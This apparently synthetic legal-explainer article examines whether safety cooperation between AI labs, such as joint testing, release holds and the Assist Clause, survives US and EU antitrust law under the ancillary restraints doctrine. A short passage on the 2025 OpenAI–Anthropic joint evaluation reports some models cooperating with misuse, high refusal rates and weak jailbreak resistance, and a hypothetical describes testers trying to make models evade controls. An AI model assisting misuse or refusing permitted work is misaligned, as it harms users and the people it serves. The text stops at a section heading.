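# The ancillary restraints doctrine and the legality of safety cooperation between AI labs

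## What is an ancillary restraint, and how do courts test for one?

The ancillary restraints doctrine is a rule of antitrust law, the body of law that protects competition between firms. A restraint is a term of an agreement that limits how a party may compete. When an agreement does nothing else, as when two rivals promise each other to keep prices up, lawyers call the restraint naked. But a restraint can also be part of a larger deal, as when a shopkeeper sells the shop and promises the buyer not to open another across the street. Such a promise is an ancillary restraint if it is subordinate to a legitimate joint project or transaction and reasonably necessary to it, and courts then judge it more leniently than a naked one.

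The doctrine took its modern form in an 1898 American opinion, and European Union law has its own version. It matters to AI labs because they compete with one another. If they agree to test models jointly or to hold back a release, that is a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors, and horizontal agreements receive more scrutiny under antitrust law than any other type.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

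Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, declares illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce among the several States". Under the accepted reading, it forbids only unreasonable restraints. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, traces that reading to the Supreme Court's 1911 *Standard Oil* decision. A literal reading would outlaw much of ordinary business, since even two lawyers who form a partnership stop competing with each other.

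Courts have two ways of deciding whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they hold some agreements unlawful without examining their effects or the reasons for them. The standard examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. Judge Smith (2021), in *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare*, repeats the Supreme Court's explanation that such agreements "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". A plaintiff who proves the agreement has proved the violation, and the defendants cannot argue in defense that their prices were fair or their industry was in trouble.

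Courts judge everything else under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. This is slow and expensive, because the plaintiff must usually define a market, show that the defendants have market power in it (the ability to raise prices above the competitive level) and show that the restraint caused actual harm. The choice of standard therefore often decides who wins, and the ancillary restraints doctrine is one of the main tools courts use to make that choice.

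### The pipe makers' case

The doctrine's founding case is *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898), decided by the Sixth Circuit, one of the regional federal appeals courts below the Supreme Court. Judge William Howard Taft, later President and Chief Justice, wrote the opinion.

The defendants were six makers of cast-iron pipe in Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alabama. Their largest customers were cities, which bought gas and water pipe through competitive bids. The six "reserved" some cities for particular members, with Atlanta going to the Anniston foundry and St. Louis to the one at Bessemer. Elsewhere in their 36-state "pay territory", a committee fixed the price of each job from mid-1895 on. The members then secretly auctioned the job among themselves. Whoever offered the largest "bonus", to be divided among the others, won the right to the contract, and the rest submitted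 higher bids for show. When St. Louis asked for bids on 2,800 tons in February 1896, the Bessemer firm bid the agreed $24 a ton and two of its partners bid $24.37 and $24.57. The Chattanooga foundry could have delivered the same pipe at a profit for $17 or $18 a ton.

In court the six did not deny the association. They argued that it had saved them from ruinous competition, that together they had no more than 30 percent of national capacity, and that their prices were reasonable. They produced many affidavits from pipe buyers who agreed. They also argued that English and American judges had long enforced partial restraints of trade when these were reasonable, and that this was one of them.

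Taft replied that the older cases had something the pipe makers lacked. He sorted the covenants (binding promises) that courts had generally upheld into five groups:

- a seller of a business or property promises not to compete with the buyer in a way that reduces the value of what was sold;
- a retiring partner promises not to compete with the firm;
- a current partner promises not to compete with the firm while the partnership lasts;
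- a buyer of property promises not to use it against the business that the seller keeps;
- an employee or agent promises not to compete with the employer after leaving.

Taft allowed that the list might be incomplete. Each promise on it was "merely ancillary to the main purpose of a lawful contract" and necessary to protect one party's enjoyment of that contract, or to protect that party against the other's misuse of it. The main purpose gives the judge a standard, because the restraint may go only as far as that purpose requires. Where the parties' sole object is to restrain competition, the judge has no such standard and can decide whether the restraint is reasonable only by relying on a private opinion about how much competition is good for the country. Taft wrote that judges who had tried this had "set sail on a sea of doubt".

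So it did not matter whether the prices were reasonable, but Taft examined them anyway and found that they were not. Pipe cost no more than $15 a ton to make at Chattanooga, including profit, yet the association's rules had barred the foundry there from bidding less than $24.25 at Atlanta. The 30 percent figure did not help the defendants either, because rivals on the Atlantic coast had to pay $2 to $6 a ton more in freight to reach most of the territory, and the six could charge what they liked within that margin.

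In December 1899, the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States* after narrowing the injunction to the interstate part of the scheme. The official summary of that decision draws a similar line: Congress may prohibit contracts that regulate interstate commerce directly "and not as a mere incident to other and innocent purposes". Lawyers nonetheless cite Taft's opinion far more often than the Supreme Court's. *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine After Dagher* attributes the authority of Taft's opinion to his later career and to the two judges who joined it, one a sitting Supreme Court Justice and the other a future one.

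### When a covenant reaches too far

Suppose a baker sells a bakery in a small town and promises not to open another there for three years. The buyer is paying largely for goodwill, which is customers' habit of coming back. Without the promise, the baker could quickly win those customers back, and no sensible buyer would pay for the goodwill. This restraint makes the sale possible, and its length and geographic reach roughly match the business being sold.

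If the covenant covered the whole state, the extra territory wouldn't protect the buyer, because customers don't travel that far for bread. It would also keep an experienced baker out of every other town. As an English court put it in a judgment Taft relied on, a restraint larger than the protection required "can be of no benefit to either" party. The same covenant might be proportionate if the business sold bread by post across the state. The law gradually came to allow broader covenants where the business needed them. In 1711, in a case about a bakehouse, an English court required such covenants to be limited to particular places or persons. By the 1890s, courts were enforcing covenants with no geographical limit where the buyer reasonably needed that much protection.

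In principle, much the same reasoning applies to duration. Customers forget the old baker, so for most of its term a thirty-year promise would keep out a competitor while doing little to protect goodwill. In practice, judges have been more lenient about time than about place, and one English case cited by Taft held that a covenant needed no time limit.

Under the *Restatement Second Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of American contract law, a promise is ancillary only if it is part of the transaction it supports. The baker's promise would not qualify if it were made a year after the sale in return for a fresh payment. A promise to stay out of a business altogether in return for $50,000 would not qualify either if there were no other transaction for it to support. If the buyer is purchasing every bakery in town and getting the same covenant from each seller, the restraint becomes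 the main purpose and the sales become secondary, as in cases Taft described.

### Products that need cooperation between rivals

Taft's examples mostly involved two parties and a simple exchange. Joint ventures among many competitors were harder to judge, and for a time the Supreme Court allowed them few restraints. Topco was a buying cooperative of 25 small and medium-sized supermarket chains, with local market shares averaging about 6 percent. It supplied its members with private-label goods like those large chains already had, and it usually allowed only one member to sell the Topco brand in each territory. The members argued that a private label is worthless unless it is exclusive. In 1972 the Court nonetheless held the territorial limits unlawful per se.

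The Supreme Court changed course in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), or *BMI*. Two organisations each sold broadcasters a blanket licence, which gave them the right to perform any composition in the organisation's catalogue for one fee. Thousands of composers were in effect selling at a common price, and CBS called this price fixing. The Court agreed that it literally was, but held that this did not make the licence automatically illegal, since two partners who set the price of their services also literally fix prices. Judges had to ask whether the practice was of a type that nearly always reduces output or one designed to make the market work better. The Court sent the case back for review under the rule of reason.

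*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) took the reasoning further. The NCAA, which governs American college sport, limited the number of televised football games and barred colleges from selling the television rights themselves. This was a horizontal restraint on price and output, a type the per se rule ordinarily condemns. The Court declined to apply the rule because college football cannot exist unless the competing teams agree on some restraints. It then examined the television plan, found that it reduced output without making anything more efficient, and held it unlawful. The U.S. Department of Justice had urged this sequence in its brief, arguing that escape from per se condemnation "does not end the case".

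The lower courts soon used these decisions to revive Taft's distinction. The Seventh Circuit's *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1985) concerned two retailers that shared a building in Burbank, Illinois. Polk sold appliances and furnishings, Forest City sold lumber and tools, and each promised not to sell the other's main lines. When Forest City bought its half of the building in 1978, the parties extended the promises for fifty years. New managers at Forest City later wanted to sell large appliances and argued that the covenant was an illegal division of the market. The appeals court treated it as ancillary, reasoning that neither firm would have built a joint store if it feared losing its customers to the other. The court insisted on judging the agreement as of the day the parties made it. It called the time of the lawsuit "the wrong focus", because by then the cooperation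 may be long over and only the restraint left.

The following year Bork (1986), in *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.*, gave the economic argument that defendants have used most since. Atlas, the sixth-largest American moving company, worked through 490 local agents. It trained their drivers, advertised nationally, found return loads and settled claims. After deregulation began in 1979, agents could easily get their own licences for interstate moves, and some took jobs on their own account while using Atlas's equipment and reputation. Atlas got nothing for these jobs. This is free riding, in which one party benefits from something another pays for. A company in Atlas's position will spend less on training and advertising, because part of the return goes to its competitors, and the network will eventually get worse. In 1982 Atlas told its agents to give up their independent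 interstate business or move it into a separate company that could not use Atlas's services. Bork held that the policy was ancillary because it made the main enterprise more effective. He added that if part of a restraint suppresses competition without creating efficiency, the restraint is "to that extent, not ancillary".

Bork then declared *Topco* "effectively overruled", but this was a lower court's inference. The Supreme Court has never formally overruled the case. It relied on *Topco* again in 1990, in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia*, when it held unlawful an agreement between two bar-review companies to stay out of each other's territory.

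In *Texaco Inc. v. Dagher* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the ancillary restraints doctrine applies to restrictions a joint venture places on its members' activity outside the venture, not to the venture's core activity. Texaco and Shell had merged their refining and petrol sales in the western United States into a joint venture, Equilon, which charged one price for both brands. Service station owners sued for price fixing. The Court ruled that the two companies no longer competed in that market but shared in Equilon's profits as investors, and that Equilon, like any firm, could price its own products. This reasoning protects companies that fully integrate their operations, pooling capital and sharing the risk of loss, but not companies that stay separate and coordinate only their prices or output.

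### The test, step by step

A modern court works through a sequence of questions, and the burden of proof changes hands along the way.

| Step | Question | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Is there a separate, legitimate transaction or joint project? | Defendant |
| Subordination | Does the restraint serve that project? | Defendant |
| Necessity | Is the restraint reasonably necessary to the project's procompetitive purpose? | Defendant |
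| Harm | Does the restraint substantially harm competition in a relevant market? | Plaintiff |
| Justification | Does the restraint have a procompetitive rationale? | Defendant |
| Alternatives | Could less restrictive means achieve the same benefits? | Plaintiff |

Courts use the tests in the first three rows to decide whether the restraint is ancillary. If a price-fixing or market-dividing agreement fails any of them, the per se rule applies. The last three rows are the steps of the rule of reason.

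Two recent appeals, both about competition for workers, show how much the outcome can depend on the first half of the table. In the Ninth Circuit case of 2021, AMN supplied hospitals with travelling nurses and had more requests than it could fill. It passed the surplus to other agencies, including Aya, on condition that they did not solicit AMN's staff. Aya began recruiting them anyway in 2015, the relationship broke down, and Aya sued. Smith held the condition ancillary because the collaboration put more nurses into hospitals, and AMN would have been less willing to share work with a rival that was free to recruit its employees. The lack of an end date did not make the promise naked, because the parties had made it when they began to cooperate.

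The other case, *Leinani Deslandes v. McDonald's USA LLC* (Easterbrook 2023), went the opposite way. McDonald's franchise agreements used to forbid each restaurant to hire anyone who worked at another, until six months after that person had left. The trial judge thought the clause ancillary because it was part of franchise contracts, and new franchises increase output. Easterbrook rejected that reasoning because a clause in a contract that increases output may contribute nothing to the increase. If a restaurant pays to train its workers, a ban on poaching may let it recover the cost, but then the ban should last about as long as the recovery takes. Recovering that cost also doesn't obviously require stopping a restaurant in North Dakota from hiring a worker in North Carolina. Easterbrook also refused to let cheaper food for customers justify lower wages for workers, who sell their labour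 in a different market. The appeals court sent the case back for evidence.

The outcome of that lawsuit depended on how the court classified the restraint. The plaintiffs had not alleged that McDonald's had market power, and they would have struggled to, since there were at least 42 quick-service restaurants within three miles of one plaintiff's home. They had therefore already lost under the rule of reason, but the per se rule did not require market power. Easterbrook called ancillarity "a defense", and Judge Kenneth Ripple concluded in his concurrence that McDonald's therefore had to prove each element of it.

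Authorities disagree about how strict "reasonably necessary" is. Bork thought judges should not measure degrees of necessity, because the legality of a contract would then depend on fine judgments about efficiency. In 1985 the Seventh Circuit accepted an agreement if it "arguably" promoted productivity when the parties made it. In the nursing case the federal government, which took no side on the outcome, asked for a stricter test, under which the defendant would have to show that no substantially less restrictive term would do. Smith refused and left the question of alternatives to the last step of the rule of reason. That choice changes who has the burden of proof. Instead of the defendant having to prove at the threshold that no milder term was available, the plaintiff must prove at the last step that one was, and only after showing harm to competition.

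Easterbrook did not adopt a least-restrictive-means test either, but his questions about geography and duration come close to one in practice. Ripple suggested more bluntly that excessive scope or length might by itself defeat the defence. The contrast is partly procedural, because Aya lost after full discovery while the McDonald's workers needed only a plausible complaint, but the two opinions also disagree on duration. Ripple cited with approval *Blackburn v. Sweeney* (1995), which had condemned a permanent agreement between former partners not to advertise in each other's territory. Smith had confined that case to promises made after cooperation had ended. A demanding threshold turns into a rule-of-reason trial before the trial, as Ripple warned, while a lax one lets competitors escape the per se rule by attaching a cartel to an insubstantial joint project.

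If a defendant shows that a restraint is ancillary, courts judge it under the rule of reason, and it can still be unlawful. The U.S. Supreme Court obscured this point in 2006 when it described an ancillary restraint as "thus valid", but the appeals courts still go on to apply the rule of reason, as the Supreme Court itself had done to the NCAA. The plaintiff can show harm directly, through higher prices, lower output or worse quality, or indirectly, through market power together with some evidence that the restraint hurts competition. Aya failed to show harm either way. Its expert compared prices where AMN had at least 30 percent of sales with prices where it had under 15 percent, but the courts found that the study did not establish that the disputed clause caused the difference. Any justification the defendant offers must also concern competition, a limit that the Supreme Court set in *National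 Society of Professional Engineers* (1978).

Small ventures rarely reach that point. Bork rejected the case against Atlas largely because its market share was only about 6 percent. If Atlas had cut its output, the companies with the other 94 percent would have taken the work and prices would not have changed. Judge Patricia Wald agreed with the result but objected to using market share as the only filter, because the Supreme Court had always looked at the full circumstances. Their disagreement hardly matters for a venture whose members hold most of their market, because it can't rely on a small market share and must defend the restraint on the evidence.

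## What did Hua and Belfield conclude about AI cooperation under EU law?

An AI lab with customers in Europe has to comply with EU competition law as well as the Sherman Act, wherever its offices are. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines what safety cooperation EU law allows between AI companies. Shin-Shin Hua was a practising competition lawyer and Haydn Belfield a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They assumed that competition law and safety cooperation are both worth having and looked for ways to reconcile them. They did not assess whether competition law on balance helps or hinders AI safety, and they mentioned American law only in passing.

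Hua and Belfield chose EU law for its reach and its penalties. The European Commission can pursue a company based anywhere if its conduct affects trade in the EU. It can fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover and order it to stop, and anyone harmed can sue for damages in national courts. They doubted that a deal among leading labs would escape notice. A competitor that had fallen behind would have a motive to complain, and it would also have evidence if it had attended the early talks.

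### Article 101

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between undertakings that may affect trade between member states and whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. An undertaking is any person or body, including a non-profit, that offers goods or services on a market. An informal understanding counts as an agreement, and companies can break the law by reaching one even if they never carry it out.

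A restriction "by object" is so harmful by nature that the Commission does not have to prove any effect on the market. The main examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit production capacity or share out customers. To classify an agreement, judges look at its content, its economic and legal context, and its aims. An agreement can be a restriction by object even if the parties had good intentions. In *European Superleague Company* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated that the parties' legitimate objectives are "not decisive", and cited an earlier case in which it had condemned an agreement among beef processors to reduce capacity. Any other agreement is a restriction "by effect", and falls under the prohibition only if it has a significant actual or potential effect on competition.

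An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- it imposes only restrictions that are indispensable to those aims;
- it does not let the parties eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

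The companies must prove all four conditions of Article 101(3). Hua and Belfield compare this stage to the American rule of reason. Under the American per se rule, a defendant cannot offer a justification, whereas in the EU even a restriction by object can in theory qualify under Article 101(3), though they warn that it very rarely will in practice. The Commission has also issued block exemptions, which are safe harbours for whole classes of agreement, including some for joint research and development (R&D).

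### Fourteen proposals

Hua and Belfield assessed fourteen forms of cooperation that researchers had proposed or companies had begun to use. Two, the Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause, were commitments for a future in which a company is close to building AI as transformative as the industrial revolution. The other twelve could start at once and included mutual monitoring, shared reports of safety incidents, joint attempts to break each other's systems, and common accounting for computing power. The table lists the eight main forms.

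| Form of cooperation | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause: a lab pledges to stop competing with a safety-conscious leader and help it | Competitors agree not to compete | Each lab makes the pledge, and if possible carries it out, on its own |
| Windfall Clause: a lab pledges to give away part of any enormous profits | A side deal between labs discourages them from expanding | Avoid the side deal; take a stepped share of profits above the threshold only |
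| Advance notice of releases | Labs learn each other's plans and may agree on a delay | Send the material to an independent body with published criteria |
| Staff secondment | Staff carry commercial secrets between competitors | Contracts, training and separate teams, or staff from a third party |
| Third-party audit | The auditor passes on secrets, or some labs cannot get an audit | An independent auditor, open to all, that shares only aggregated or anonymous data |
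| Bounties for finding bias or safety flaws | A competitor that reports a flaw reveals its own technology | Share the minimum, or make it public |
| Standards | The standard shuts some competitors out | Open procedure, voluntary use, fair access |
| Publication norms | Labs agree to withhold research or products | Voluntary guidance; partial publication in place of a ban |

Most of the twelve nearer-term proposals involve sharing information, which is risky when the information is confidential, recent, specific to one company and drawn from a large part of the market. Safety monitoring needs this kind of information, because old or averaged data would not show whether a leading lab is neglecting safety today. Hua and Belfield usually suggest giving the work to an independent third party, such as the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, charities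 and academic groups. The third party must keep what it learns to itself. Hua and Belfield cite a Swiss consultancy that broke competition law by helping producers of organic peroxides run a cartel, even though it sold none itself.

Advance notice is legally riskier than monitoring because it concerns future products and gives competitors a chance to object. If a lab then agreed with them to hold back a model, the Commission could treat this as an output restriction and therefore as a restriction by object. Publication norms carry the same risk once they go beyond advice and prohibit a release. The labs would have to explain why publishing a redacted version, or sharing the work with a trusted circle, would not be enough. They would also have to show that the gain in safety outweighed the loss of competition. Hua and Belfield thought this harder than in the standard cases, because the benefit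 of keeping a piece of research from criminals is more difficult to measure than, for example, the battery life of a fire alarm.

The Windfall Clause would apply if a company's profits passed an extreme threshold, such as $1 trillion. If a company signed it with a charitable trust, Article 101(1) would not apply, because the trust would not be an undertaking. But a company may want its competitors to sign too, and an agreement between them to sign could indirectly restrict output if they held back sales to stay under the threshold. Hua and Belfield rated this risk low because the Commission would need solid evidence that companies were likely to behave that way.

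### The limited role of ancillary restraints

Hua and Belfield mainly advise avoiding an agreement, removing its restrictive part, or proving that it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3). Their argument does not depend on the ancillary restraints doctrine. Their article, which is more than 120 pages long, applies the doctrine once, to information shared through seconded staff, and otherwise mentions it only in a footnote on Article 101(3).

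Secondment shows why the doctrine is useful there. Suppose two labs run a lawful joint project on safety research and one lends the other an engineer. The engineer will learn something about the host's technology, costs and plans, and may need to reveal something about the home lab's work. On its own, this exchange could breach Article 101(1). As an ancillary restraint it falls outside the prohibition, provided that it passes three tests:

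- it is directly related to the project, meaning subordinate to it and evidently linked with it;
- it is objectively necessary, meaning that the project would be impossible without it;
- it is proportionate, meaning that it lasts no longer and covers no more than the project requires.

For the second test, Hua and Belfield cite *Métropole télévision (M6) v Commission* (2001), a judgment of the EU's lower court. That judgment is more lenient than they report, since it allows a restriction if the main operation would be "difficult or even impossible" without it. The strict version of the test comes from the Court of Justice's ruling in *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014). MasterCard relied on the *Métropole* wording to defend a default fee that merchants' banks paid to cardholders' banks. The Court replied that a restriction is not ancillary just because the main operation would be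 harder or less profitable without it. It also let the Commission rely on a realistic, less restrictive alternative, a ban on setting the charge after the transaction. MasterCard objected that it would never have adopted such a ban unless a regulator intervened, but the Court thought this did not matter so long as the card system would remain economically viable.

*Métropole* also remains important for holding that courts do not weigh benefits against harms when they decide whether a restraint is ancillary. The shareholders of TPS, a French satellite television service, had given it exclusive rights to four general-interest channels for ten years. They argued that TPS needed the channels to break into a market dominated by Canal+. The judges held that this argument concerned commercial success and belonged under what is now Article 101(3). Two other services had launched without the channels,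 so exclusivity was not necessary to launch one, and ten years was too long in any case. The Commission had nevertheless exempted the same clause for three years, because it could consider the difficulty of entering the market when deciding whether to grant an exemption.

The EU test is therefore harder to pass than the American one, which requires only reasonable necessity. Labs could not pass the EU test by arguing that they would cooperate more willingly, or at less commercial risk, with the restraint than without it. But a restraint that passes gets more protection in the EU, where it is lawful if the main project is lawful. In the United States, an ancillary restraint is still subject to the rule of reason.

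A secondment should meet the necessity test fairly easily, since engineers cannot work in a joint team without learning about it. Hua and Belfield worried more about proportionality. A secondee who mixes every day with a competitor's employees will probably hear information unrelated to the project, and the home lab will be tempted to use it. They recommended strict contracts, training in competition law, and placing the secondee in the safety team, away from sales and marketing. They could not rule out leaks even with these precautions, and suggested that the Partnership on AI might send its own staff instead.

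### The Assist Clause

OpenAI published the Assist Clause in its Charter in April 2018. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wanted to prevent a race late in development that left no time for safety precautions.

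A pledge that one company makes alone falls outside Article 101(1) because there is no agreement. That changes if OpenAI persuades a competitor to adopt the same clause. It may also change without any contact between labs, if several publish matching pledges and the Commission sees the announcements as a way of reaching an understanding. Hua and Belfield cite an investigation in which the Commission took the preliminary view that container shipping lines had broken the law by publicly announcing future price increases. Companies may still adapt to what their competitors do, but each must decide independently.

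Carrying out the pledge would also be lawful if the lab slowed its research or moved its engineers to safety work without consulting the leader. If it discussed the timing with the leader, the slowdown could count as an agreement. The Commission might then treat the pledge and the slowdown as one continuous infringement, which usually means a larger fine.

Joining the leader's project would require an agreement. The R&D block exemption might cover it, but if advanced AI improved on existing products, the partners' combined market share could not exceed 25 percent. Hua and Belfield thought a leader and its partner might well exceed that limit. Outside the exemption, they expected the most legal trouble where both companies could have built the system alone, where launch was near and where the remaining competitors were weak. They therefore advised labs to start cooperating as early as possible.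 That advice is hard to follow under the clause, which would typically take effect when a project may be only two years from success.

Such an agreement would probably have to meet the conditions of Article 101(3), and Hua and Belfield found two serious difficulties with this. The first is proving that racing makes AI less safe, which the case for the clause depends on. Competition law normally presumes that rivalry gives consumers better products, including safer ones, so the labs would need evidence that racing does harm and that their agreement would reduce it. They would also need to show that closer monitoring or auditing could not achieve as much. Hua and Belfield suggest that labs could rely instead on savings from pooling skills and equipment, which are easier to measure. These savings might justify the assistance, but they would do little to justify the promise to stop competing,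 which would have to be indispensable to achieving them.

The second difficulty is that the law requires some competition to survive. Hua and Belfield call this a "catch-22" because the more competition remains outside the agreement, the more likely the agreement is to be lawful, but the less it does to stop the race. They propose a middle course in which enough labs join to slow the race while others carry on. They expected this to happen anyway, because some companies would refuse to join. But to satisfy the law, those companies must be viable competitors, and the clause was meant to stop viable competitors from racing.

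Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, reaches a similar result under American law from the wording of OpenAI's Charter. If OpenAI had promised only to stop competing, a court might see a unilateral act, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not cover. But OpenAI also promised to start assisting the other project and to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements", so that project would presumably have to consent. The arrangement could then be an unlawful agreement to restrict output. Felstead adds that the clause may never take effect, because the Charter does not define a value-aligned project or specify how close to building AGI it must be.

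On both readings, a lab runs the least legal risk if it withdraws from the race alone and helps nobody. Its withdrawal still removes a competitor, as an agreement would, and gives the lab no assurance that anyone else will slow down.

### Changes since 2021

The R&D block exemption that Hua and Belfield analysed was due to expire at the end of 2022. The Commission replaced it in 2023, along with its guidelines on horizontal agreements. The new exemption keeps the 25 percent market share limit for competitors, so Hua and Belfield's doubts about whether it would cover the leading labs still apply.

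A larger change concerns the other way an agreement can fall outside Article 101(1), which Hua and Belfield mentioned in a footnote. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule that prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the Court held that it fell outside Article 101(1) because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of the legal profession. The Court later applied the same reasoning to the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping rules. This reasoning is attractive for safety agreements because it can cover rules that serve the public interest directly, whereas an ancillary restraint has to serve a lawful transaction or activity. Hua and Belfield were cautious about it, noting that the rule in *Wouters* had a public-law character that the Assist Clause lacks.

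Lawyers have often conflated the two doctrines. For instance, *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football* traces the ancillary restraints doctrine to *Wouters* when describing how Advocate General Rantos applied it to the disputed rules in his advice to the Court in the Superleague case. According to Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception*, the Court itself has never linked the two doctrines.

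The Superleague case concerned rules that let football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, block new competitions between clubs. In December 2023 the Court narrowed the *Wouters* route. It described the route as one for rules that a professional or sporting association adopts in pursuit of ethical or similar objectives, and it excluded restrictions by object. Wolters Kluwer's contributor, who had represented complainants in a related case about skating, calls the exclusion unnecessary and asks whether it has made the exception practically obsolete. In a comment on the article, the legal scholar Steve Weatherill objects that the Court presented a new rule as if it had always been the law. He also notes that the Court applied the rule again in January 2024, to minimum fees set by a Bulgarian lawyers' association.

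AI labs have some room to argue about the first limit, since an industry body that adopts safety rules for its members resembles a professional association in some respects. The second is harder to avoid. If labs agreed to withhold or delay models and a court classed this as a restriction by object, they could not use *Wouters*, however good their reasons. They would have to prove all four conditions of Article 101(3), including that the agreement benefited the users of their products and not only the public at large.

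## Which joint safety commitments could count as ancillary?

Labs can argue more easily in the United States than in the EU that a safety commitment is ancillary, but even there the commitment must serve a joint project. The obvious candidate for such a project is joint testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

That summer each company ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, while Anthropic tested models that powered ChatGPT at the time (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and published their results in August. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing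 than OpenAI's o3 to cooperate with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, and resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) less well than o3 and o4-mini.

The exercise carried little antitrust risk. Customers could already use all of these models, and publication gave every other competitor the same findings. Felstead suggests that the labs may have tested only released models for fear of antitrust scrutiny, though ordinary commercial secrecy would explain the choice equally well. But testing a released model reveals its flaws only after the public has it. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.

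### A testing agreement with five clauses

Suppose two leading labs go further and test each other's models before release. For a year, each gives a team of the other's testers access to every new model, and the testers try to make it assist an attack or evade its controls. Each lab goes on building, pricing and selling its own products. Their contract has five clauses:

- each lab sends the other its test results;
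- neither lab may use those results in its products;
- neither lab may hire the other's testers during the project;
- neither lab releases a model until the agreed tests are finished, or until 30 days have passed;
- neither lab trains a stronger model until both consent.

No court has ruled on an agreement like this, so the classifications that follow are analysis and not settled law.

The joint testing itself should qualify as a legitimate project, because the labs pool staff, tests and computing power, and customers get models with fewer flaws. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that outside testers can catch problems that a lab's own staff miss, and doubts that such work would raise serious antitrust concerns. In their 2000 guidelines, the federal antitrust agencies said they would apply the rule of reason to restraints reasonably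 necessary to an "efficiency-enhancing integration of economic activity". The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, but the courts apply much the same test.

The exchange of results is the core of the project and does not by itself limit how either lab may compete. But a competitor could learn from scores on an unreleased model how capable the next product is and perhaps when it will launch, and Felstead warns that such knowledge can weaken competition even without a formal agreement. Under a milder clause, the labs would send findings only to safety staff and leave out release dates, prices and general capability scores. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which eases antitrust rules for joint research, similarly excludes exchanges of information that a venture does not reasonably require. With those limits, the exchange should be lawful.

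The bar on using results in products resembles a promise on Taft's list, in which a buyer agrees not to use purchased property to compete with the seller's remaining business. The bar serves the project because neither lab would open an unreleased model to a competitor that was free to copy it, but its wording is too broad. If testers find a method that defeats one lab's safeguards, the other lab's model may have the same weakness, and the clause would stop that lab from using the finding to fix it. Products would get worse, and the testing would serve much less of its purpose. The labs could rewrite the bar to protect trade secrets such as training methods, allow safety fixes, and expire once the information is public. Under Bork's reasoning in *Rothery*, a court could accept the part that protects secrets and treat the rest as not ancillary.

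The no-hire clause affects a different market, the one for testers' labour. A lab might hold back its best testers if the competitor could recruit them halfway through the project. The nurse-staffing agency AMN won with a similar argument, but its contract only stopped the other agency from soliciting staff. The labs' clause would also prevent the hiring of a tester who applied unprompted. A ban on solicitation, combined with confidentiality duties, would remove most of the risk, so a strict court could reject the full ban. The clause avoids the worst faults of the McDonald's one, since it covers only people on the project and ends when the project does. But if the labs renewed the programme every year, the ban could last indefinitely, so it would be safer to tie it to each tester's own assignment. The labs probably couldn't defend the clause by pointing to safer models, because Easterbrook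 refused to let customers' gains justify workers' losses.

The 30-day hold is an output restriction, and it would probably be illegal per se if two competitors agreed to it for its own sake. Here it supports the testing, because tests meant to catch flaws before release are of little use if the model goes on sale before they finish. The hold ends when the tests do, whatever the results, and neither lab gets a veto.

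A plaintiff would attack the length of the 30-day delay. If the tests need ten days, a lab whose testers work slowly can keep a competitor's product off the market for another twenty. A month also matters in this industry. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) reports a finding by the evaluation institute METR that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Thirty days is about a quarter of that doubling time.

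A less restrictive clause might let a lab release early if it told the public that the tests were incomplete. The labs could answer that each would skip the tests precisely when a competitor's launch put it under pressure, and that neither would staff a programme on those terms. That argument is probably enough to avoid the per se rule. Labs with large market shares would then have to defend the hold on releases under the rule of reason, with evidence about how long the tests take and what they find.

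The consent clause is very likely not ancillary. The labs can test the present model without halting training of the next one, and the clause gives each lab a veto over its competitor's research with no deadline and no criteria. A promise to submit the stronger model for testing once it exists would serve the project just as well. If the labs reply that stronger models are too dangerous to train without mutual consent, they are giving a different purpose, slowing development, and a court would then probably treat the clause as a naked restraint. The clause could also put the rest of the contract at risk, because a plaintiff would present the testing as cover for the veto. The labs might try to save the clause by linking it to a failed test, so that neither trains a successor until the failing lab has fixed the flaw, but that would be an agreement to a coordinated pause.

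### Four versions of a coordinated pause

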